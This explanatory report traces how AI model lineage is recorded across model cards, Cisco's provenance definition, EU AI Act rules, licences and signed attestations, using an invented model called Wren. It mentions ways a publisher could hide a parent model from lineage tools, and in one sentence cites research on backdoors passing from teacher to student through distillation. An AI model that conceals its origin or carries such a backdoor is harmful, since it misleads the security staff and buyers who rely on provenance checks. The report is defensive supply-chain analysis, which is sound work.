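# Tracing who built an AI model: how lineage is recorded and why the records can conflict

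## What it means to trace who built an AI model

An AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour. A large model has billions of weights, and only a few organisations can afford to train them from scratch. Everyone else starts from weights someone has already trained. Tracing who built a model means establishing which earlier models, data and companies contributed to it, and how strong the evidence is for each.

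In this invented example, a software company called Finch wants a model that answers questions about insurance claims. It downloads the weights of a general-purpose model from another company, Basalt. It then pays a third company, Lectern, for access to a much stronger model, asks that model 200,000 questions and saves the answers. Finch trains Basalt's model further on those answers and releases the result as Wren. A fourth company, Harbour, runs Wren on its own servers and charges customers per query.

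Basalt's model is the *base model*, the already trained model from which Finch made another. Finch did this by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further, starting from its weights. Because the training material consisted of another model's answers, Finch also used a form of *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Finch is also the *publisher*, the organisation that releases a model under its name, whether or not it trained the weights.

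Wren's history has two further complications. Finch in fact fine-tuned two copies of Basalt's model, one for accuracy and one for tone, and combined them through *merging*, averaging their weights without further training. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a merged model inherits from every model that went into it. Harbour then uses *quantisation*, storing each weight at lower numerical precision, so that Wren fits on cheaper hardware. This can change the model's answers, especially where exact arithmetic matters, but Harbour still sells the altered model as Wren.

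*OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a real model with a history like this. On its *model card* (the page a publisher writes to describe a model, often with machine-readable fields), NVIDIA describes it as a derivative of Qwen2.5-7B, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. In its documentation for the *OpenReasoning* family, NVIDIA also reports generating the training material, 5 million worked solutions, with DeepSeek R1 0528, a model from another Chinese developer. A fourth company, Featherless, hosts at least one member of the family, the 32-billion-weight version, in a quantised eight-bit format (*OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B*, 2025). This case is easy to trace because NVIDIA itself disclosed the parent and the teacher.

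### Six questions inside one

"Who built Wren?" has no single answer because it is several questions at once. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, distinguish six kinds of information about a model's supply chain. They work at the network-equipment maker Cisco and at VAIL, a company that compares models by their behaviour. Applied to Wren, their scheme looks like this:

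| Question | Answer for Wren |
|---|---|
| Organisation: who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model? | Finch released it, Basalt licensed the base model, Harbour distributes access |
| Weight lineage: from which earlier weights do these weights descend? | Basalt's model, by way of two fine-tuned copies, a merge and (at Harbour) quantisation |
| Data: where did the training and test material come from, and who changed it? | Basalt's original training text, which Finch has never seen; Finch's questions; Lectern's answers |
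| Influence of other models: which models wrote or graded training material? | Lectern's model |
| Operational control: who hosts the model, and who can update or replace it? | Harbour, for anyone who buys access there |
| Behaviour: which other models does it resemble in use? | Perhaps Lectern's in style and Basalt's in its odder mistakes |

The name on a model's label identifies only who released it. That matters for accountability and jurisdiction, but most of the model's lineage remains unknown.

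Weight lineage is easy to confuse with the influence of other models. Wren's weights started from Basalt's. Wren contains none of Lectern's weights, which Finch never had access to, and only text passed from Lectern's model to Wren. Even so, Lectern's model may have done more than Basalt's to shape what a policyholder reads on the screen.

The company that controls how a model runs may not be the one that built it. Harbour trained no part of Wren, but it could replace the model overnight with a different version under the same name. Users of OpenAI's GPT-4 experienced a similar change. Cesarano and Monperrus recall a well-known test in which the model's score at identifying prime numbers dropped from 84% to 51% within three months. OpenAI had published no list of changes, and users had no way to go back to the earlier version. A publisher can also lose control of a model it built. When another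 company downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, the publisher may have no means of updating the model or seeing what users type, even if its name is prominent.

Behaviour differs from the other items in the list because resemblance is not a kind of origin. Chang and colleagues include it because it can provide evidence about origin, but they say explicitly that it does not define a derivation.

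*Lineage* is the chain of earlier models from which a model's weights descend. *Provenance* is the wider account of a model's origin, including its lineage, data, developers, custody and rights. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make much the same distinction for data, with lineage covering where an item has been and what happened to it, and provenance adding who created it, under what authority and with what rights. Usage varies, however, and Chang and colleagues reserve "model provenance" for the descent of the weights. A record that gives Basalt's model as Wren's whole provenance would be complete in their sense, but it would lack the data, developers, custody and rights that the wider sense includes.

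### Who needs to know

Security staff ask where a model came from because it can inherit flaws from its parents. Suppose a researcher finds that Basalt's model leaks private data whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Finch has to test whether its fine-tuning removed the flaw, and Harbour's customers will not think to ask whether Wren has it unless they know that Wren descends from Basalt's model. Staff who find a flaw in Wren can also check each of its parents for the source.

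Forward searches can fail badly. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, contained 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that no software connected the dataset to its descendants, so nobody could list them all.

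Lawyers ask who built a model because each parent model may come with conditions. Basalt's licence might require credit or restrict commercial use. Lectern might forbid customers to train other models on its answers, and clauses like this now concern the US government too. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accepts distillation as a legitimate research technique but accuses six Chinese developers of using it on American models in breach of the terms of use.

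Buyers and governments want to know who built a model before they adopt it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees considered these adapted models far harder to trace than telecommunications equipment, and replacing them can take months.

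The six-way division helps a buyer decide what to look for, which depends on the worry. Chang and colleagues link the fear that a foreign company will read data or cut off service to hosting, ownership and update rights. Fear of inherited defects concerns weights, data and teachers. A sanctions rule may legitimately depend only on the publisher's home country. If Finch is American and Basalt is not, a ban based on the publisher's country allows Wren, which is fine for some of these purposes but makes the ban useless for others.

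After an incident, the question is who is liable. If Wren wrongly tells a policyholder that a claim is void, the cause might lie in Basalt's training data, a bad answer from Lectern's model, Finch's merge or Harbour's quantisation. The companies that hold the relevant records might also have to pay, which gives them a reason to publish little about the model's origin. Cesarano and Monperrus list exposure to liability among the reasons firms keep lineage opaque, along with trade secrets and data licences that prevent disclosure.

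### Three sources of an answer

Evidence about origin comes from what somebody states, from what somebody signs, or from what an examiner can measure in the model itself.

Statements are the most common. They include model cards, technical reports, registry entries and the *AI bill of materials*, a structured list of the models, datasets and software that went into an AI system. Finch's private training logs are also statements, and they matter more than the equivalent logs for ordinary software. A programmer with the source code and the right tools can often rebuild a conventional program and check that the resulting file is the same. But training a model a second time yields different weights, because small variations in how the hardware orders its arithmetic compound over millions of steps, so Finch cannot regenerate its log if it loses it. Whoever makes a statement may also be wrong or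 lying. When Cisco released a tool for comparing models, it noted that people can fake the documentation in open repositories and remove or change important details.

A signature adds certainty about who made a statement. An *attestation* is a signed statement by a named party that a given step or fact is true. Typically the signer computes a hash of the model file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash together with the claim. A customer can then confirm that the file is the one Finch signed and that nobody has edited the claim since. These checks don't show that the claim is true. They would pass even if Finch falsely signed the words "trained from scratch", or if an intruder had tampered with the training run before Finch signed the result.

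Measurement does not depend on Finch's word. A *fingerprint* is a pattern already present in a model's weights or answers that an examiner uses to recognise the model or its descendants. A *model watermark* is a pattern that the owner deliberately puts into a model to recognise it later. For example, Basalt might have trained its model to give a peculiar reply to a nonsense question, and could now put that question to Wren. A collection of such inputs with their expected outputs is a *trigger set*. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an owner has to prepare a watermark in advance, whereas an examiner can look for a fingerprint in a model that nobody marked. Conclusions drawn from fingerprints are generally probabilistic.

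Access limits what an examiner can measure. If Finch publishes Wren's weights, Basalt can compare them directly with its own. A customer of Harbour sees only answers, and two models can give similar answers for many reasons, such as shared training data. *DistDNA* (2026), which presents a way to recognise models from their responses, cautions that a claim of copied weights or shared ancestry needs evidence beyond similar responses. *Stemma* (2026), which presents a related method, says its scores should be read alongside documentation, licences and development records, and never used as the sole basis for enforcement.

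### How records come to disagree

A *lineage record* is any document, log, signature or registry entry that states a model's lineage. Suppose a bank is thinking of buying access to Wren and collects several of its lineage records. Finch's card lists Basalt's model as the only parent. A consultant hired by the bank reports two parents, Basalt's model and Lectern's. The parent entry on Harbour's page is blank.

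Finch and the consultant may mean different things by "parent". Licensors, standards bodies and laboratories define derivation differently. Cisco, whose own definition is based on the weights, observes that one reviewer can call a pair of models related and another can call the same pair independent, both with defensible reasons. NVIDIA describes its OpenReasoning family in one place as distilled from DeepSeek R1, but the card for the 7B model gives the Qwen parent. The two descriptions are compatible, but readers who relied on only one would draw different family trees depending on which they read. The names of the tests also vary. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of trigger test called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. More evidence does not resolve a conflict of definitions, so the parties have to agree on what they are asking.

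Harbour's blank entry may mean only that nobody there wrote anything down. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), companies that take models from public repositories rarely record how they alter them afterwards. Chang and colleagues avoid treating a missing entry as a denial in their own study. They describe some model families as having no documented descent from Qwen weights, rather than calling them independent.

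A Finch engineer might also make an honest mistake, such as copying the wrong version number onto the card. The official page for the NVIDIA model lists its parent as Qwen2.5-7B. But a revision of the card, NVIDIA's *OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B Overview*, lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a variant that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. That revision is on an unofficial mirror of Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. The discrepancy may be a similar mistake, though the reason for it is unknown. Measurements can also be wrong. An examiner may accept an unrelated model as a relative (a false match) or fail to recognise a real descendant (a false miss).

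Finally, somebody may be lying. Finch could hide its model's parent by deleting Basalt's name from the card, swapping the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads) and making many modifications. Cisco lists all three as methods of concealment. Basalt could make a *false ownership claim*, using evidence that wrongly shows an independently built model to descend from its own. *Stemma* acknowledges that people could misuse its method to support such a claim.

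The bank cannot tell from the records whether Finch left Lectern off the card because it used a narrow definition, forgot the entry or wanted to hide a breach of Lectern's terms. It also cannot assume that matching records are independent. Featherless, a hosting company, repeats on its page that the 32B model derives from Qwen2.5-32B, but it most likely took this from the publisher's card. If so, the two pages count as one source.

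## Who counts as the builder in standards, licences and law

Wren has one parent according to Finch's card and two according to the bank's consultant. Which count is right depends on how "parent" is defined. Cisco has published a definition in a technical standard. The EU has rules on who counts as a model's provider, companies that release weights put their own definitions in licences, and governments put others in purchasing rules. Depending on which rule applies, any of the four companies can count as Wren's builder.

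### Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution

Cisco wrote its *Model Provenance Constitution* (2026) to accompany its toolkit for comparing models, since a tool that reports two models as related needs a definition of "related". The definition concerns weights alone. Two models have a link if at least one of five conditions holds:

- **Direct descent:** a developer started training one model from the trained weights of the other.
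- **Indirect descent:** one model learned from the other through distillation.
- **Mechanical transformation:** someone altered the weights without training, for instance by quantisation, merging or pruning (removing weights).
- **Identity:** the two files match byte for byte.
- **Transitivity:** any chain of the conditions above connects the two models.

Finch's two fine-tuned copies descend directly from Basalt's model, and Finch's merge and Harbour's quantisation are mechanical transformations. Descent is transitive, so the version on Harbour's servers also descends from Basalt's model. Real chains can be just as long. Chang and colleagues record that NVIDIA trained its AceReason-Nemotron-7B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made from Alibaba's Qwen weights. They class NVIDIA's model as a Qwen descendant.

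Cisco also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count as a link. One is independent reproduction. Open LLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer as Meta's Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch. The 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 are not linked either, because neither started from the other's weights. Nor are models that share only a vocabulary, a training objective or the random seed that set their starting values. Cisco argues that if a shared architecture were enough, a licensor could claim every model of the same design, and security staff would look for flaws that the models never inherited.

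Cisco's conditions set no minimum share of inherited weights. To build *Solar Open 2*, a 250-billion-weight model, the South Korean company Upstage carried over only the 2.3% of weights that survived a change of architecture from Solar Open 1, set the rest at random, and trained the result on about 12 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads). Under Cisco's conditions, this appears to count as direct descent, just as briefly fine-tuning the old model would.

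Cisco requires one of three kinds of proof before a reviewer can record a link. The first is official documentation from the publisher that explicitly names the parent and the method. The second is verification of the weights themselves, by matching hashes, comparing layers or rerunning the script that made the derived model. The third is third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited, which is a lenient standard because a widely cited analysis can be wrong. Similar names or architectures are not enough. Chang and colleagues add that statistical similarity between weights is not enough on its own either, so a high score from Cisco's own toolkit does not establish a link.

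### Doubtful pairs

When the evidence is ambiguous, reviewers using the Constitution must label the two models independent. Cisco defends this rule by arguing that a false link does immediate harm, because it can lead to a licensing accusation, an ownership claim or an incident notice to customers. Cisco expects that manual review, a licence audit or forensic analysis will later reveal a missed link.

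The second half of that argument is weak. Something has to prompt a later check, and a record that lists Wren as independent gives nobody a reason to look. If Basalt's model turned out to leak private data, Basalt would warn only the users of its known descendants. The missed link would harm Harbour's customers and the policyholders whose data leaked, though none of them took part in the review. Basalt may also lose credit or fees.

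Misses are also more likely when a model has been heavily altered. Help Net Security reports that Cisco's toolkit misjudged four of 111 test pairs, all of which involved drastic rebuilding, such as distilling a 12-layer model into four narrower layers. A publisher that wants to hide a parent model therefore has good reason to rebuild it drastically, and even more reason under a rule that treats models of doubtful origin as independent.

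One default cannot suit every purpose, because the harm from each kind of mistake depends on the purpose. Let *p* be the probability that two models are related, *F* the harm from wrongly treating them as related, and *M* the harm from wrongly treating them as independent. Treating them as related does less expected harm when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrongful licence accusation costs €500,000 and a missed breach costs €50,000. Basalt should accuse Finch only if it is more than 91% sure. But if testing Wren for the leak costs €2,000 and missing the leak costs €200,000, Harbour should run the test if it thinks the chance of a leak is above 1%. In practice, too, accusing someone surely requires much more confidence than running a precautionary test.

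Cisco's default therefore makes sense for accusations but is a poor guide for security work. A third label would help by separating models whose relationship couldn't be determined from models that are unrelated. In their study, Chang and colleagues would have labelled a model "unclassified" if its name were the only evidence of a parent.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns responsibility, so its central term is *provider*. The provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on the Act that a developer that uploads a model to an online repository is the provider, not the repository's host, and that a company that commissions a model and releases it is also the provider. If Finch had paid Basalt to build Wren from scratch,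 Finch would be the provider even though Basalt did the training.

*Article 53* of the Act gives providers four main documentation duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XI, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XI*, lists what the regulators' file must contain, including training methods, key design choices, and the type and provenance of the data. Annex XII, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, lists the information for the other companies, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, release date, architecture, licence and data.

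Neither annex has a separate entry for a parent model, though a fine-tuner could hardly describe its training method without mentioning the parent. The public summary is more useful for lineage. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* has one entry for parent models and another for models that generated synthetic training data. Finch would have to fill in both if it were a provider.

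Whether Finch is a provider depends on how much it changed the model. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

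The guidelines include a formula for estimating the training computation of many large language models: *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP). If Basalt trained its 7-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens, the training took about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the threshold is a third of that, 1.4 × 10²³. Finch's 200,000 answers, at 1,000 tokens each and read three times, come to 600 million tokens. Training two copies on them takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Finch would have to do nearly 2,800 times as much training to reach the threshold.

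Almost every ordinary fine-tune also falls short of the European Commission's criterion. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking, and says it may change its approach.

The threshold also depends on what the original developer discloses. If Finch does not know how much computation Basalt used and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead fixed at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model carries systemic risk. For Wren the fixed threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a quarter of the one that applies when Basalt publishes its figures. A company that used 5 × 10²² FLOP to modify Basalt's model would be a provider if Basalt kept its figures secret but not if Basalt published them, even though the weights would be identical.

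Even a modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. This documentation is meant to supplement the original developer's file. But a developer that releases a model free of charge under an open licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, doesn't have to prepare the file for regulators or the information for other companies, unless the model carries systemic risk. If Basalt qualifies for this exemption, there would be no original file for Finch's documentation to supplement.

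For Wren as it stands, Basalt is the provider of the underlying general-purpose model and Finch is not a provider at all. Lectern has duties for its own model. None of these duties requires anyone to record that Wren came from Basalt's weights and Lectern's answers. If Basalt had clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution and use, a company that then built the model into a product for the EU market would become the model's provider under the guidelines, however little it had changed the model.

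Duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These dates come from the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the same page, so a court could reject their one-third test.

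An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed duties for many high-risk AI systems, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that it withdrew nothing already in force. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August.

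### Licences that control the name

Licensors mostly want credit and control over later use, and some secure credit by regulating the names of derived models. Upstage's conditions for Solar Open 2, for example, cover any model created, trained, fine-tuned, distilled or improved using Solar. The new model's name must begin with "Solar", related public material must prominently carry "Built with Solar", and a copy of the licence must go with the model. If Basalt had used these terms, Finch would have to release Wren as Solar-Wren.

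Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 (2024) has a similar clause. Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create, train, fine-tune or otherwise improve another model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Large publishers seem to comply. Chang and colleagues compared 46 models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family by behaviour. All nine with Llama ancestry have names starting with "Llama", but only one of the 27 with Qwen ancestry has "Qwen" anywhere in its name. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such naming rule. A buyer who judged Nemotron's ancestry by its names would therefore find Meta's contribution but miss most of Alibaba's.

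Both clauses apply to derived models, including ones that contain none of the licensor's weights. They can also conflict. If Basalt's model came under Meta's terms and Lectern's under Upstage's, the name of Finch's model would have to start with both "Llama" and "Solar". Finch could ask one licensor for an exception, but it could not follow both clauses literally.

These clauses are weaker further down the chain. Suppose a fifth company fine-tunes Solar-Wren without working directly with Solar Open 2. Upstage's summary of its terms does not make clear whether this counts as "using" Solar Open 2. The company should at least receive a copy of the licence if Finch passed one on, but publishers often fail to carry licences over from one model to the next.

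Licence terms can also affect the EU exemption for open models. The European Commission's guidelines allow a licence to require credit, but a licence that requires separate permission above a certain number of users does not count as free and open-source. Llama 3.1's licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Meta would not qualify for the exemption.

### Is a teacher an ancestor?

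These rules disagree most about Lectern. In the classic form of distillation, a developer trains the student to match the probabilities that another model calculates for every possible next token. Finch saw only Lectern's finished answers. Cisco's Constitution counts formal distillation as a link but specifies that training on synthetic data alone "currently is not" one. Lectern's model is therefore not an ancestor of Wren under the Constitution, although both Meta's and Upstage's terms would cover what Finch did.

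There is good reason to leave text out, because text written by models is all over the web and developers collect it without knowing which model wrote it. If any such text created a link, most recent models would be related and the word would be useless. The European Commission faced the same difficulty in defining training computation, and it excludes the computation used to generate publicly available synthetic data, partly because it may be impossible to tell that data from other public text.

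But Finch bought 200,000 answers from one known model rather than picking up stray text, so it could name that model on its card without having to investigate. The Constitution is also inconsistent. It defines provenance as a chain of weight derivation, yet it includes formal distillation, which transfers no weights either. It is hard to see why learning from a teacher's probabilities should count as descent when learning from 200,000 of the same teacher's answers does not.

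Security is another reason to record teacher models. Chang and colleagues cite research in which specially built backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) passed from teacher to student through distillation. This doesn't show that backdoors pass as easily through ordinary text, but it does make the teacher worth investigating, whatever the relationship is called.

The line between distillation and training on generated text is difficult to apply even with good documentation. NVIDIA calls its OpenReasoning models distilled, though DeepSeek R1 supplied only written solutions. A reviewer who relies on that description would record a link, because Cisco accepts an official document naming the teacher and the method as proof. Another, looking at the procedure, would see training on generated text and record no link. Cisco wrote the Constitution to prevent such disagreements,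 and it lists synthetic data among the areas it expects to revisit.

The Commission has taken a middle position for a different purpose, which is deciding whether a model carries systemic risk. The developer adds up the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If it generates 100 private training samples and keeps only the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100, but not the computation used to train the teacher model. If Finch's model had been large enough for this to matter, Finch would have had to count the computation used to produce Lectern's answers, but not the far greater amount used to build Lectern's model.

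Much of the dispute comes from using one "parent" field for two relationships, weight lineage and the influence of other models. Chang and colleagues already separate the two in their six-part scheme. A model card with separate entries for the base model and the teacher would give a licensing lawyer and a security analyst the information each needs, even if they disagreed about what "ancestor" means.

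### Rules about country of origin

Stemler and Fordyce write in *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility* that organisations and policymakers increasingly treat a model's origin as a risk in its own right. The paper defines origin as who built the model, what data it was trained on and which upstream sources it came from. The builder, the data and the upstream sources can easily come from three different countries, so a purchasing rule based on origin has to specify which of them counts.

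For example, the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek from its systems. This plainly covers DeepSeek's own models, but it is less clear whether it covers a model like NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B, whose weights Alibaba trained first, DeepSeek second and NVIDIA last. An official who takes "developed by" to refer only to the developer of the finished model would allow it, while one who also counts the developers of earlier versions would not. The ban is less likely to cover NVIDIA's OpenReasoning models, because DeepSeek supplied only training text for them.

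A rule based only on the publisher's country can also exclude too much, as Chang and colleagues point out. It bars a foreign company's model even when a local buyer runs the weights on machines the company cannot access.

Suppose that Finch and Lectern are American, Basalt is Chinese and Harbour is Irish. Wren would be allowed under a ban on Chinese publishers but not under a ban on Chinese weights. A rule that data must stay with an American host would exclude Harbour's service but allow Finch to run the same weights in Ohio.

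### Who built Wren, by rule

The table applies each rule to Wren as Finch made it, with Basalt's model available in the EU and Lectern supplying only text.

| Rule | Who counts as the builder | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's Constitution | Basalt's model is the ancestor; Lectern's is not | Finch trains on Lectern's token probabilities |
| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | Basalt, as provider of the underlying model | Finch uses more than a third of the original computation, or Basalt excludes the EU |
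| Solar-style licence on Basalt's model | Basalt gets its name on the product | Basalt chooses a licence without a naming clause |
| Solar-style licence on Lectern's model | Lectern gets its name on the product | The terms cover only weights |
| Ban by publisher's country | Finch | Another company releases the model under its own name |
| Ban by origin of weights | Basalt | Finch trains from scratch |
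| Rule on hosting and control | Harbour | The buyer runs the weights itself |

Finch could fill in a form for each of these rules truthfully and end up with records that name four different companies. The simplest remedy is to write in each record which rule it follows. Unlike "Parent: Basalt", the entry "No other ancestor under Cisco's five conditions" gives the bank a claim it can check and leaves room to ask about teachers.

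## Signed records and bills of materials

Suppose Finch adopts that wording and states on Wren's card that, under Cisco's five conditions, Wren's only ancestor is Basalt's model. The bank downloads the card and the weights from a public repository, where either could be a fake. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers have uploaded models under names that imitate those of reputable organisations. It also cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could let strangers upload models from other people's accounts. If Finch digitally signs the card and the weights, the bank can check that both came from Finch.

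### Signing a release

Google, NVIDIA and other companies developed a shared way of signing models through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The first full version of the software came out in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. That June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format. Finch can sign with a key it already owns, but the software's default is Sigstore, a public signing service for open-source software. With Sigstore, the process goes like this:

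1. Finch's software computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer and the model card. With the common SHA-256 method, each hash is 256 bits long however large the file is.
2. The software writes a *manifest*, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. A Finch employee logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. The software creates a fresh pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking signatures. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the public key to the employee's account, typically for only ten minutes or so.
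4. The software signs the manifest with the private key, which Finch never needs again.
5. Finch submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Anyone can add entries to Rekor, but nobody should be able to alter or delete one. Rekor returns proof that it holds the entry, and Finch publishes the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in one small file beside the model.
6. The bank tells its own software which signer it expects. The software checks the certificate, the signature and the log proof, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the whole check fail.

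Finch signs one manifest rather than each file because the files must work together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that separate signatures would let users mix and match signed files. Someone could pair an old Wren tokenizer with new Wren weights, and every signature would still be valid.

Hashing takes up most of the time needed to sign a model. The software that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe splits a large file into chunks *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, one gigabyte each by default, and computes *H*(*H*(*C*₁)‖…‖*H*(*C*ₙ)), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing the 30-gigabyte release of Llama 3.1 8B took 1.5 seconds. The 2,276-gigabyte release of the 405B version, which was far too big for the machine's memory, took 32 minutes. Verification needs the same hashing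 plus about six milliseconds. Computing time is therefore not a good reason to leave a model of Wren's size unsigned.

Rekor stores its entries in a *Merkle tree*. It hashes neighbouring entries together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash covers the whole log. To prove that the log contains Finch's entry, Rekor supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level, and the bank can recompute the top hash from these and the entry. The proof contains about log₂ *N* hashes for a log of *N* entries, or about 30 for a billion entries.

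Sigstore's public log is patterned on Certificate Transparency, a public log of website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of the certificate authority DigiNotar. These logs help detect misuse but do not prevent it. If a thief signs a fake Wren from a Finch employee's account, the signature will pass, but the log entry is public, so Finch can spot it if someone there is checking. A publisher that signs with its own key instead of Sigstore's may have no log entry at all. Red Hat explains that the signature file then contains only the public key or the certificate chain.

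### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or account signed the files, and that the files have not changed since. It does not prove that the signer built the model or that anything on the model card is true.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, makes this explicit by ending every signed claim with the words "as attested by identity A". The claim may be that a model has a certain hash, came from a certain process and inputs, or has some property, such as a test score. The bank decides whether it trusts A before it checks the signature. If A turns out to have lied, the bank can stop trusting A.

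This is a sensible way to decide which models may run on a company's servers, but it is weaker as evidence of lineage because it relies on somebody eventually catching a lie. If Finch left a second parent model off its signed card, the bank might never find out. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who built the signing software, acknowledge that a signature on its own gives the user no information about how a model was produced.

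Red Hat's walkthrough shows that people can sign a model they didn't build. The reader downloads IBM's Granite 3.2 2B, signs it under their own login and runs the check, which succeeds. When the reader then deletes a configuration file, the check fails. Both results are correct because the software only tests whether the files match what the reader signed. Big companies also sign models that others built. A screenshot in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, in NVIDIA's catalogue with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's certificate authenticates that copy of the model.

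CoSAI lists protecting intellectual property among the benefits of signing. If a producer signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a fake as one of them. But signing doesn't stop another company from taking the producer's weights and signing them as its own.

The time of signing also matters. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them in its catalogue. If Finch did the same, an insider could alter Wren between training and signing, and the altered file would still get a valid signature. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

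Harbour's quantisation changes the weight files, so Finch's signature will fail on Harbour's version, and Harbour has to sign its own. Harbour's customers never receive any files, so they can't check either signature.

### From one release to a chain

To document Wren's lineage, Finch has to sign a statement about how it made the model. The in-toto framework provides a general format for such statements, called attestations. Each has a *subject*, which is a file identified by its hash, and a *predicate*, which is the claim about that file. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) defines a predicate for describing a software build, with fields for the build's type, parameters and inputs, and the system that ran it.

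In Finch's attestation, the subject would be Wren's weights, the inputs would include Basalt's weights and the file of Lectern's answers, and the builder would be Finch's training cluster. If Basalt has signed an attestation for its own model, the hash of Basalt's weights appears in both records, as the output of Basalt's training and as an input to Finch's. The bank can follow that hash from Finch's record to Basalt's, and then to Basalt's data if Basalt has described it.

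CoSAI divides adoption into three maturity levels. For Wren they would work roughly like this:

| Level | What Finch signs | What the bank can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The hashes of Wren's files | The files are the ones Finch signed |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Also a link to Basalt's signed release | Basalt signed the files that Finch names as the parent |
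| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy | Also machine-readable statements about data, training and test results | Wren meets the bank's own rules, if Finch's statements are true |

OpenSSF's format provides the first level. According to the documentation for version 1.1.1 of the model-signing software, the signed statement is essentially a list of file paths and hashes. CoSAI wrote in September 2025 that support for signed provenance was an aim for future releases.

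SLSA has a separate scale for builds, on which level 1 requires an attestation about the build, level 2 a signed one from a hosted build service, and level 3 a hardened service that is difficult to tamper with. Even a level 3 record may omit an input. The SLSA 1.2 specification, which the developer ralphbean quotes in *Relationship between resolvedDependencies and an SBOM*, describes completeness of the input list as "best effort", at least through level 3. The documentation of an in-toto software library, *package v1*, treats the accuracy and completeness of the inputs as implied by the identity of the builder, which means the bank should believe Finch's list if it trusts Finch's cluster.

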